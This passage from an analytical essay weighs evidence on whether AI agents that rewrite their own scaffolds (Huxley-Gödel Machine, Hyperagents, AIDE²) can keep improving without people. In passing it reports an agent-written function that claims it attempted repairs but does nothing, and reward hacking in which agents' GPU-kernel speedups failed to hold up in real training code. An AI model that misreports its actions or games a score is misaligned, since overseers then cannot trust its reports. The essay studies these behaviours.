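Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of the original, proof-based Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every edit uses the same amount of resources and that finding proofs uses none. The pooled pass rate falls far short of perfect knowledge. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is just its own score, and the system can identify a productive line of agents only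 by creating and testing the descendants.

It is hard to tell from an agent's code whether it has become a better improver. Wang and colleagues highlight an edit that lets an agent make several self-modifications in one step, and suggest that this creates further levels of self-improvement. Part of the edit is a function meant to resolve errors automatically. It writes messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module" and reports that it attempted a resolution, but it never installs or repairs anything.

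A more informative test is to start the old and new improvers from the same agent, with the same number of attempts and the same evaluator. A difference in the results then can't come from inherited code.

### An improver that can rewrite itself

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind. They wanted to remove one of the limits of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which two of them had worked on. In that system, a language model follows a handwritten prompt to study a failed attempt and write the instruction for the next edit. The agent can't change this prompt, which is about GitHub issues and coding ability and is therefore useless for most other work. Also, getting better at a task outside programming, such as writing poetry, doesn't imply that an agent gets better at modifying its own code.

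A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains both the task agent and the improver. The improver can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

The seed is deliberately minimal. Its task agent calls the model once and returns the answer. Its improver has a command line, a file editor and the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase", followed by the location of the code. The program also receives the location of earlier test results, but the instruction doesn't mention them.

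On Polyglot, the system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and number of rounds. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Making the improver editable therefore brought no visible advantage in coding, though it removed the need for the handwritten coding prompt.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot training, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour. The agents practised on getting the robot to walk forward, but the final test was to get it to raise its torso as high as possible, which jumping does better than standing tall. The scores are medians of five runs.

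| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Seed hyperagent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with an improver that never changes | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The researchers customised the Darwin Gödel Machine by rewriting its fixed prompt to describe the new task and include the task agent's code and results. That change alone raised its paper-review score from 0 to 0.590. The full hyperagent system scored higher, but the difference from the customised version was not statistically significant on either task. The hyperagent system seems to have found for itself roughly what a person could supply by rewriting a prompt. That saves some work with each new kind of task, but it doesn't show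 that the system designs improvers better than people do.

The most relevant comparison is with the hyperagents whose improver never changed, because they had the same seed and number of rounds. They did significantly worse on both tasks, so changes to the improver probably helped.

However, the zeros in paper review make the gap look bigger than it is. The seed's answers were in the wrong format, so the evaluator could not read them. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and say it doesn't mean the model can't review papers. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero, but at least one of its five runs reached about 0.5, which suggests that getting the format right is enough to gain much of the score.

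### The same starting agent, a different improver

To measure editing skill by itself, Zhang and colleagues introduce "improvement at k", or imp@k. An improver M starts from a task agent A and makes up to *k* new task agents, from A or from agents it has already made. M itself stays the same throughout. If A* is the new agent that does best on validation tasks, and S is the score on separate test tasks, then

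imp@k = S(A*) − S(A)

If A scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, for example, imp@50 is 0.25.

The test used a third kind of task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing the one whose descendants had improved on it the most within a few generations. None had worked on mathematics. To find out which part mattered, the researchers also transferred the task agent and the improver separately, using the seed's version of the other part.

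| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that an improver can become better at improving. When the researchers transferred only the improver, the worst run scored 0.55, while the best run with nothing transferred scored 0.13. Both sets of runs used the same model and starting task agent, so the difference must come from changes that earlier runs had made to the improver. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such benefit, with a median imp@50 of 0.0 on mathematics grading.

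The transferred improvers had acquired tools for analysing earlier results, records of which versions did well, and a memory for storing conclusions. In one run, a note recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that version 66 had started accepting 94% of papers. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. Keeping such notes isn't specific to reviewing papers, which probably explains why the skill carried over.

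### How much a start from zero exaggerates

Like the starting reviewer, the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. With only four possible grades, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.25. ProofAutoGrader, a human-written grader with one long prompt and a single model call, scored 0.670 on the same test. An imp@50 of 0.630 therefore covers nearly the whole distance from a broken program to an ordinary good one.

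The seed improver usually failed to fix even the format, probably because its instruction didn't include checking the results. An improver that checked them would immediately find that every answer was invalid. Learning to do this is a real gain in editing skill, the same one the imaginary bug-fixing agent made when it began to study its failed repairs. But an improver can make this gain only once, and any competent programmer would have included that step in the seed.

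The advantage looks much smaller in a longer experiment, in which hyperagents worked on mathematics grading for 200 rounds with an improver that could keep editing itself. Those that started from a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, and those that started from the seed reached 0.610. The difference is three tasks out of 100 and isn't statistically significant. So the systems that began with the poor improver closed almost all of a gap that had been about 0.6 in the 50-round test. The transferred hyperagents also had a head start, since they came from 100-round runs on other tasks.

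The two experiments also hint that little improvement follows the first big gain. A transferred improver that stayed fixed for 50 rounds reached 0.630, while one that could edit itself for 200 rounds reached 0.640, a difference of one task in 100. If the first jump in editing skill had led to a second of similar size, the difference should have been larger. The gain factor therefore seems to be far below 1, though scores near the top of the scale are also harder to raise.

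Starting from ProofAutoGrader avoids the format problem. One transferred improver raised ProofAutoGrader's score from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 rounds, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full grading benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search. This shows that the system can improve a program that already works. But Zhang and colleagues describe only a transferred improver starting from ProofAutoGrader, so the result doesn't show whether the seed improver would have done worse.

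The comparison also counts attempts rather than the amount of computation used. An evolved improver can make more model calls in each round, up to a time limit, so part of its advantage may come from doing more work per attempt.

Another experiment let the hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, they rediscovered a standard formula for balancing promising agents against rarely tried ones within a few rounds. Average scores on paper review and robot training were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences is significant, but as in the comparison of prompts, self-editing seems to recover most of what a person would have built by hand.

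Zhang and colleagues report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the cause. They don't claim to have shown accelerating improvement.

### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

AIDE², a system that Srikanth and colleagues built at the company Weco AI and described in September 2026, controls for computing by giving every agent the same budget. In its inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a way to score it, and rewrites the program until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on model calls and running code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The rewritten research agent can therefore score higher only by using the same money better.

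The tasks involve training machine-learning models, solving optimization problems like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The outer loop ranks agents by their average hidden score, not by the scores they see while they work:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r(x̂ₜ)

Here x̂ₜ is the solution that agent *a* submits for task *t*, r is its hidden score, and T is the number of tasks. A rewrite becomes the new starting point only if its grade g beats the best so far. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible scores, so using hidden scores changed many decisions.

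The seed was a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent that always builds on its highest-scoring program. Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two repeat runs also produced improvements, but one accepted only two rewrites and the other four.

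The seven accepted gains average about 0.011, not far above the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that Srikanth and colleagues treat as too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. The final grade is also probably a little too high, because it is the highest of many noisy grades.

Four benchmarks that played no part in the search are more informative. ALE-Bench has long optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has tasks in realistic research code. For WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike anything in the search. The table gives averages and standard errors. Versions 47 and 85 are the rewrites accepted at steps 47 and 85.

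| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 clearly beats the production agent on ALE-Bench, although the seed already matched it there. Its lead on the weather task is large but comes from three runs on one problem. The gap on MLE-Bench is about one standard error, and the two agents tie on FML-Bench. Both later versions did better than the seed on every test. Most of that improvement came by version 47, and the last two accepted rewrites made a clear difference only on ALE-Bench.

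The fall in reward hacking comes from a separate test in which agents sped up small programs for graphics processors. The researchers timed each program in isolation, which gave the score the agents saw, and then put it into the training code of a real model. They counted a case as reward hacking if less than half of the speedup survived or the program crashed. The rate was 55% for the seed, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85 (roughly 21, 15 and 12 of 38 cases). The production agent's rate was 39%. Nobody knows which edits caused the fall.

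Version 85 differs from the seed mainly in how it searches and how it records earlier attempts. It switches between five drafting strategies, including a cautious one and an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it applies a different strategy to its best solution. It also replaces the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary. The summary makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, so it can make more attempts on the same budget.

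Not every edit contributed. One rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, never changed a choice. Another edit repaired one task's scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the script rather than exploiting it. The repair could have raised the agent's grade on that task without making it a better researcher, though it can't explain the results on the outside benchmarks.

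The new scaffold also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in version 85, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the seed scaffold. On MLE-Bench, however, the new scaffold gave Fable 5 no measurable gain.

These results are good evidence that a self-editing loop can produce an agent as good as one that engineers spent years on. They provide very little evidence about whether the loop gets better at improving agents, because the improver never changed. Weco's production agent wrote all 99 rewrites using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. By Sunehag's stricter definition, the main run is only repeated improvement. Version 47, for example, was the agent being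 rewritten until version 63 replaced it, but it wrote none of the rewrites.

### Putting the discovered agent in charge

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately in what they call the "ignition test". They compared version 47 and the production agent as improvers in the outer loop. Each had three runs of 50 steps, and all six runs began with version 47 as the agent to be improved.

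The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. Version 47 seemed faster, since its average grade reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. The researchers consider both results inconclusive.

Three runs per improver are too few to detect a small difference. Suppose that final grades from the same improver typically vary by 0.01 from run to run. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of about 0.008, four times the difference they observed. To detect a true advantage of 0.005 at two standard errors, each improver would need

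n = 8 × 0.01² / 0.005² = 32 runs

At the main run's pace, 50 steps take about four days, so 64 runs done one after another would take more than eight months. The apparent difference in speed is no more reliable, because one lucky edit early in a run could account for much of it.

Scaffold scores may also have a ceiling on these tasks with this model and budget, since both averages ended very close to the 0.778 that the main run reached. If so, even a much better improver would finish with the same score and would differ only in how quickly it got there.

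The ignition test also can't show whether the search made its agents better improvers, because it didn't compare them with the seed. It compared version 47 with the engineers' best agent, which is the right opponent for deciding whether to promote version 47 to the outer loop. If the seed would have reached only 0.76 in the outer loop, a tie with the engineers' agent would mean that the five accepted rewrites had turned a mediocre improver into a good one. If the seed would also have reached 0.78, the rewrites added nothing to its editing skill.

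Still, the tie weakly supports the idea that skill at tasks carries over to editing. The search had selected version 47 for its research results, and that version did no obvious harm when it replaced an agent developed over two years. But this may depend on the choice of tasks, since some of them involved improving scaffolds.

### Which thresholds the three systems reach

The three systems differ in which of the four possible thresholds they reach.

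| System | Edits its own scaffold | Beats human work at equal cost | Becomes a better improver | Continues without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Yes | Not shown | Not tested directly | Not shown |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Not shown | Yes, from a very weak start | No |
| AIDE² | Only in the ignition test | Suggestive | Undecided | Not shown |

In AIDE²'s main run, one agent rewrote another. Version 47 worked on a copy of its own code only at the start of the ignition test, and the copy that did the editing did not change.

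AIDE² comes closest to beating human work, using eight days of search where the engineers took two years. But Srikanth and colleagues don't compare the costs, and the engineers' own agent wrote the rewrites. They also describe the discovered agents as complex and hard to interpret, which matters for a product people have to maintain. In a larger run with GPT-5 mini and 8,000 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's score on all of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%, above any human-designed agent on the leaderboard with the same model. But on related tasks that weren't used in the search, the agent solved 40.1% and the human-designed SWE-agent solved 39.6%, a difference of about one task.

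Only Hyperagents shows an improver that became better at improving. The gain was large, it carried over to a new kind of task, and the experiment traced it to the improver, so recursive improvement of a scaffold is possible for at least one step. But the initial improver had no instruction to look at its own results, and most of the advantage disappeared in the longer runs. For the improvement to continue, an improver that already does such obvious things would have to find changes that make it better again.

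None of the systems has shown that it can keep improving without people. Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and in AIDE² the researchers replaced the improver once, by hand. A self-bootstrapping system would have to replace its own improver repeatedly, and judge which improver is better more reliably than Srikanth and colleagues could from six runs of 50 steps.

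## How much of the gain comes from human design

Engineers were improving AI models' results with better scaffolds long before models began to write their own. The main argument against treating self-editing as a threshold is that a model that edits its scaffold is doing the same ordinary software engineering, inside a loop whose tasks, scoring and rules people designed. Its gains also may not last, because developers tend to train useful scaffold features into the next model.

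### Gains from scaffolds that people built

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much models improved when engineers applied various techniques after initial training. It measured each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model to reach the same score without the technique.

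Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Prompting a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. LATS, an agent scaffold, had a gain above 10 on a programming test, though it used about 80 times as much computation per answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated these figures from other researchers' results and didn't have much confidence in any single estimate. Several of the techniques involve some further training, so they aren't purely scaffold changes.

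More recent studies test one model in several scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, with several fuller ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and the much more elaborate OpenHands scored 66.4%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

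With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and its evolved scaffold scored 59.5%, which is between the scores of mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. About 34 of the 40 points gained seem to have only brought it level with mini-SWE-agent, one of the simplest scaffolds that people use, though the comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differ.

Human-built scaffolds don't always differ this much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens used per solved task varied more, by up to 40 times. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard covering 18 models and found even larger differences in cost. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for a particular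 benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that this saving equals roughly two years of progress in making models cheaper to run. The specialised scaffolds may be tailored too closely to their benchmarks to help elsewhere.

There is also no single best scaffold for models to rediscover. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from benchmark to benchmark, and OpenAI's own Codex never gave GPT its highest score. On 15 customer-service tasks in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40.0% to 66.7%, a difference of four tasks, depending only on the scaffold. If every new combination of model and task needs its own adjustments, an automatic scaffold editor has a lot of routine work to do, even if it never invents anything.

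Models already do some of this work well. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these scaffolds, it outscored the larger GPT-5.4, which ran without one, on all four benchmarks. A scaffold based on human design still did better on some tasks, mainly those where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed code.

The ideas are mostly familiar too. Srikanth and colleagues list ten representative kinds of rewrite that AIDE² tried and rejected, and match nine of them to known methods, such as tournament selection and rules for when to restart a search. This fits well with the claim that self-editing automates ordinary engineering. But self-editing may still be a qualitative step toward self-bootstrapping AI, since people also improve AI systems through ordinary engineering.

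### What people supplied to each loop

The edits are only one part of a self-improvement run. The table shows where the other parts came from in four of the best-known systems.

| | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed scaffold | Short improver written by the researchers | Simple coding agent written by the researchers | Minimal task agent and improver written by the researchers | Stripped-down version of the company's older agent |
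| Tasks | Parity problem chosen by the researchers | Public coding benchmarks | Coding, paper review, robot training and mathematics grading, chosen by the researchers | Machine-learning, optimization and scaffold tasks, chosen by the researchers |
| Evaluator | Researchers' scoring function | The benchmarks' tests | Tests, reviewers' decisions, a simulator and experts' grades | Hidden scores set up by the researchers |
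| Selection rule | The improver picks its successor, using the researchers' score | Researchers' formula for choosing parents from an archive | Researchers' formula, editable in one experiment | Researchers' rule: keep a rewrite only if it beats the best grade |
| Stopping rule | Preset number of rounds | 80 rounds | Preset number of rounds, such as 100 or 200 | 100 versions, including the seed |

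Models that companies had already trained wrote the edits, and people supplied nearly everything else. The main exceptions are in the selection rules. STOP's improver contains the code that picks its own successor, so it can change how it picks, and one Hyperagents experiment let the system rewrite the formula for choosing which earlier versions to modify.

Some of these human choices probably matter a lot. Srikanth and colleagues picked varied tasks for AIDE² so that general methods would beat tricks that help with only one task, and they gave every agent the same budget. The agent's good results on outside benchmarks may owe as much to these decisions as to the rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually failed at paper review until researchers rewrote its fixed prompt by hand.

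But the table can't show how much each part contributed, and it doesn't distinguish one-time contributions from continuing ones. In all four systems, people did most of their work before the run began. A longer project in which people stayed involved gives a sense of what they might need to do during a run.

### A month of human steering

In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) entered a research agent in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge. The challenge asks teams to predict how human cells will respond when scientists turn down particular genes, without any such data from the cell types they are tested on. A prediction scores 0 if it is no better than predicting the average response, and 1 if it is as accurate as a repeat of the real experiment.

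The agent ran 4,550 experiments over 34 days, but the official grader accepted only two submissions a day, so the agent needed a local evaluator that approximated the official one. All model weights stayed frozen. The official score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, which moved the team from 608th to 123rd place out of 1,458, and the final entry came 102nd out of 807 in a blind test on new cells. The campaign cost about $7,700.

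One researcher steered the agent by chat, and the developers of its research software edited the scaffold directly. Wang and colleagues counted 178 steering messages from the researcher, with a median length of ten words. Of these, 42 asked for changes to the scaffold, 29 gave research directions and 20 were corrections. The rest were status checks, approvals and decisions about what to submit.

The researcher sent the most valuable message on the fifth day, after noticing that one of the six measures in the official score was zero for every entry. The grader gave a zero to any prediction whose error was above a threshold, so the agent couldn't tell from this measure whether its predictions were improving. The system then began to track the raw error as well. The largest gain of the campaign followed, 0.045 points, or about a third of the total improvement.

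The researcher's technical suggestions had mixed results. A suggestion to use a generative model shaped every later entry, but a specific published method the researcher suggested passed the local tests and then lowered the official score. Surprisingly, progress often followed vague encouragement to look for new ideas, though it might have come anyway.

Most of the large improvements followed a change to the evaluator or the scaffold, some made by people and some by the agent. The developers released two major updates to the research software. The agent added a job queue and made evaluations 3.4 times faster. It also repaired its evaluator on day 16, when an entry's official score improved but its local score got worse. The agent traced the disagreement to its test cells, whose measurements were much less noisy than those in the challenge, and discarded some of the data to match the challenge's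 noise level. The correlation between local and official scores rose from 0.24 with the first version of the evaluator to 0.79 with the second and 0.88 after this repair.

This case shows that people don't have to supply every improvement to the evaluator. But the agent found the fault by comparing its scores with official ones, so it still relied on an evaluator that someone else had built.

After one message, the agent kept to rules that it could write down and check, such as never submitting an entry unless asked, but the researcher had to keep repeating advice about where to put effort. The researcher asked it 14 times to use idle processors, including four times after it had built a tool for that purpose, and told it about 13 times to keep exploring after a success. The number of steering messages per 0.01 points of improvement rose from about 11.5 early in the campaign to 19.1 at the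 end, partly because later gains were smaller.

It also worked for up to about 21 hours without input from the researcher. In that time, eight parallel agents ran 259 evaluations and combined four refinements into an entry that set a new best score. The researcher's contribution therefore took few hours, but it would be hard to do without. How hard is uncertain, because this was a single campaign with no comparison run in which the researcher stayed silent.

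### Whether the next model absorbs the scaffold

Weng (2026) predicts in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that models may eventually absorb many scaffold improvements. Something similar has already happened with prompts, where clever wording became less important as models got better at following instructions. Weng expects models to keep needing tools, context and a clearly stated goal. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison found models competent at writing prompts for themselves, after doubting a year earlier that they could do it well. He had a hunch that companies had trained them to do so (Willison, 2025).

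Bug-repair results fit the idea of absorption quite well. In the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9%, almost as much as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored in OpenHands. OpenHands still helped the newer model, but its advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points to 5.5. It removed about 29% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer model's, so the drop isn't just because the newer model had fewer failures left to fix.

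Hu and colleagues found the same trend on SWE-Bench Pro with Qwen models. The advantage of OpenCode, another full-featured scaffold, shrank from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two scaffolds were nearly tied at 34.3% and 33.7%, although some weaker DeepSeek models gained more from OpenCode.

The evaluation group METR got a similar result on a broader set of tasks. It measures an agent's "time horizon", roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a very simple loop and found no significant difference. GPT-5 also did no better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold. But people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and METR ran its tests without a user.

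The pattern reverses on harder tasks. On ProgramBench, which requires an agent to build a whole program from scratch, only the newest models reliably benefited from a more complex scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code. Hu and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained their models specifically on bug repair, which would reduce the need for a scaffold on those tasks. Newer models therefore seem to need less help from scaffolds on familiar work, but benefit from them on work that earlier models couldn't do at all.

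Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, directly tested whether a model can absorb the gains from its scaffold. They ran a model in a scaffold, trained a copy of it on records of those runs, and measured how well the copy did without the scaffold. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 43.6% in a scaffold that called it 85 times per problem. The trained copy levelled off at about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

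They also give a theoretical reason for the gap, using the problem of finding a route through one-way streets. Suppose the model can answer only one kind of question, whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The scaffold can still find out whether there is a route from *s* to *t*:

1. Start a list of reachable junctions that contains only *s*.
2. Ask the model which junctions have a street leading to them from a junction on the list.
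3. Add the new junctions to the list.
4. Repeat until *t* is on the list or there is nothing new to add.

Each question is trivial, but the number of rounds can grow with the size of the map. A model without the scaffold passes its input through a fixed number of layers, regardless of the map's size. Gai and colleagues prove that such a model can't solve every map if the length of its written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. The proof assumes that NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture which implies that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can't solve this route problem in general.

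A model that writes out more reasoning steps can escape this limit. In a separate arithmetic experiment, a model trained to reason for longer matched and then beat a short-reasoning model that used a search scaffold. Absorption therefore remains possible, but the result suggests that training on a scaffold's records isn't enough by itself and that the next model also needs to be larger or to reason for longer, which is often true of new models.

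Absorption would preserve the gains, since the next agent would start with them built in. But they would reach the weights through a training run that a company designs and pays for, so a loop that edits only scaffolds couldn't accumulate them on its own. Some of its old edits might also become useless. For instance, AIDE²'s final scaffold gave the stronger model Claude Fable 5 no measurable gain on one of two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will probably stay important or become more so, but say future models might design the tools they need as they go. They also speculate that a company could train a model inside its own scaffold and improve both together, which outsiders would find hard to copy. They couldn't tell from their data whether Anthropic already benefits from this.

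### The compiler comparison

The first compiler for the programming language Rust was written in another language, OCaml, because no Rust compiler existed yet. Once it worked, its developers wrote a new compiler in Rust, and each version since has compiled the next. Rust no longer depends on OCaml, although it needed an existing language to get started.

The fact that people wrote the seed scaffold doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself afterwards, because the loop uses its seed only once. People build the first version of every machine, so if a human-made start ruled out self-sustaining operation, no machine could ever achieve it.

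The comparison with the Rust compiler is less helpful for the rest of the table. A loop uses its tasks and evaluator in every round, whereas the Rust compiler stopped needing its OCaml ancestor once it could compile itself. Engineers also still write the new features of each Rust compiler.

A fixed set of tasks isn't necessarily a problem either. Self-bootstrapping excludes new human contributions, and a benchmark that exists before the run starts isn't new. The system depends on new human work only when the benchmark stops distinguishing good edits from bad ones and someone has to write a harder one. The counterargument is therefore weak against the seed but much stronger against the evaluator, especially in research like the virtual cell campaign, where the best evaluator is an outside experiment.

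### Doing the same work faster

Even if self-editing only automates ordinary engineering, it could make that work much faster. AIDE² took eight days to produce an agent comparable to one that engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues expect such loops to shift part of the bottleneck from engineers' time to compute, which a company can add quickly.

How much this speeds up the whole process depends on what people still have to do. Suppose that editing scaffolds takes 80% of a team's time, and designing tasks and interpreting results takes 20%. If editing becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

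1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

times as fast. That is about 3.6 times for *s* = 10, and it can never exceed 5. A fivefold speed-up would matter enormously to a company, but it would be a single jump. To go further, the system would have to take over some of the remaining 20%, as the virtual cell agent did when it repaired its evaluator. Even then, the agent had to wait for a grader that returned two scores a day.

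The counterargument would look stronger if self-editing added little to the best human scaffolds, if its gains disappeared with each new model, and if people still had to step in just as often as runs got longer. Evidence for the threshold view would include self-edited scaffolds that keep their lead across several generations of models, and systems that write harder tasks for themselves and also improve on tasks that people wrote. It would also support the threshold view if people had to steer less for the same amount of progress, provided the remaining problems weren't simply getting easier.

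The evidence on strong starting points is mixed. Meta-Harness added only 1.7 points to a scaffold that engineers had already tuned. But ELITE, using the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, raised mini-SWE-agent from 71.7% to 83.3% on 60 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models gained far less on the same benchmark when people replaced mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode. The models and task samples differ, and 60 tasks aren't many, but ELITE's result is the best sign so far that self-editing can still find substantial gains with a strong model after the obvious faults of a weak starting scaffold are gone.

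## What a scaffold can achieve when the weights stay fixed

ELITE's results with Claude Opus 5.5 don't show how long a system can keep improving by editing its own scaffold while the model stays the same. New tools and clearer instructions help, but the same network still has to read every error message and write every patch. The frozen-weight ceiling is the best performance any scaffold could get from a model with fixed weights. If this ceiling exists and is low, a loop that edits only scaffolds will stop well short of self-bootstrapping.

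### The argument for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, derive the ceiling from a simple fact about sums. Suppose an agent starts at quality V₀ and gains dₜ in round *t*, where every gain is positive. After *T* rounds its quality is

V₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

If nothing the agent can reach has a quality above some limit B, this total can't exceed B, so

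d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ B − V₀

however many rounds there are. For example, if an agent repairs 40 of 100 bugs and no version of it could ever repair more than 90, all its future gains add up to at most 50 bugs. At most ten rounds can add five bugs or more, and at most 50 rounds can add one or more. The same holds for gains of any size, so the gains must shrink toward zero. Conversely, if every round adds at least some fixed amount, however small, quality eventually passes any limit.

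Nothing in this algebra concerns language models. Two assumptions make the connection:

- Rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of results that the agent can reach, even though the weights stay the same. An agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, for instance, and then use it in later rounds to check patches that it couldn't check before.
- The weights set a final limit on quality, which holds for every scaffold the model can construct.

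Together these imply that an agent with frozen weights eventually levels off but can improve quickly before then, perhaps faster and faster for a while. Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee that an agent's abilities are stable. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used proof-checking software to verify the algebra, but they stress that it can't verify the assumptions.

### What the inequality leaves out

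The theorem measures quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so the score has to level off whatever happens to the agent's ability. The inequality is informative about ability only if B is a limit on what the agent can do, rather than the top of the scale.

On a scale with no maximum, gains can shrink toward zero and still add up without limit. If round *t* adds 5/*t* points, the first three gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.67. The total is 14.6 points after 10 rounds, 25.9 after 100 and 37.4 after 1,000, and it eventually passes any number. If round *t* adds 5/*t*² points instead, the total never exceeds 8.3. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that a scaffold whose reach expands while its gains shrink "still levels off", which isn't true in general. Their paper's two cases are a fixed ceiling and a gain that always stays above some minimum, and the 5/*t* agent fits neither.

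This gap matters more in theory than in practice, because the 5/*t* agent improves too slowly for anyone to call it an intelligence explosion. It would need about 1.8 million rounds to double the total it had after 1,000.

### Data on repeated revision

To see how real agents behave, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran mini-swe-agent 1,650 times on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. In each run, Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had up to four rounds to write and revise a patch. Depending on the run, the model started each later round with no information about the previous attempt, with the previous patch, or with that patch and a list of the tests it still failed.

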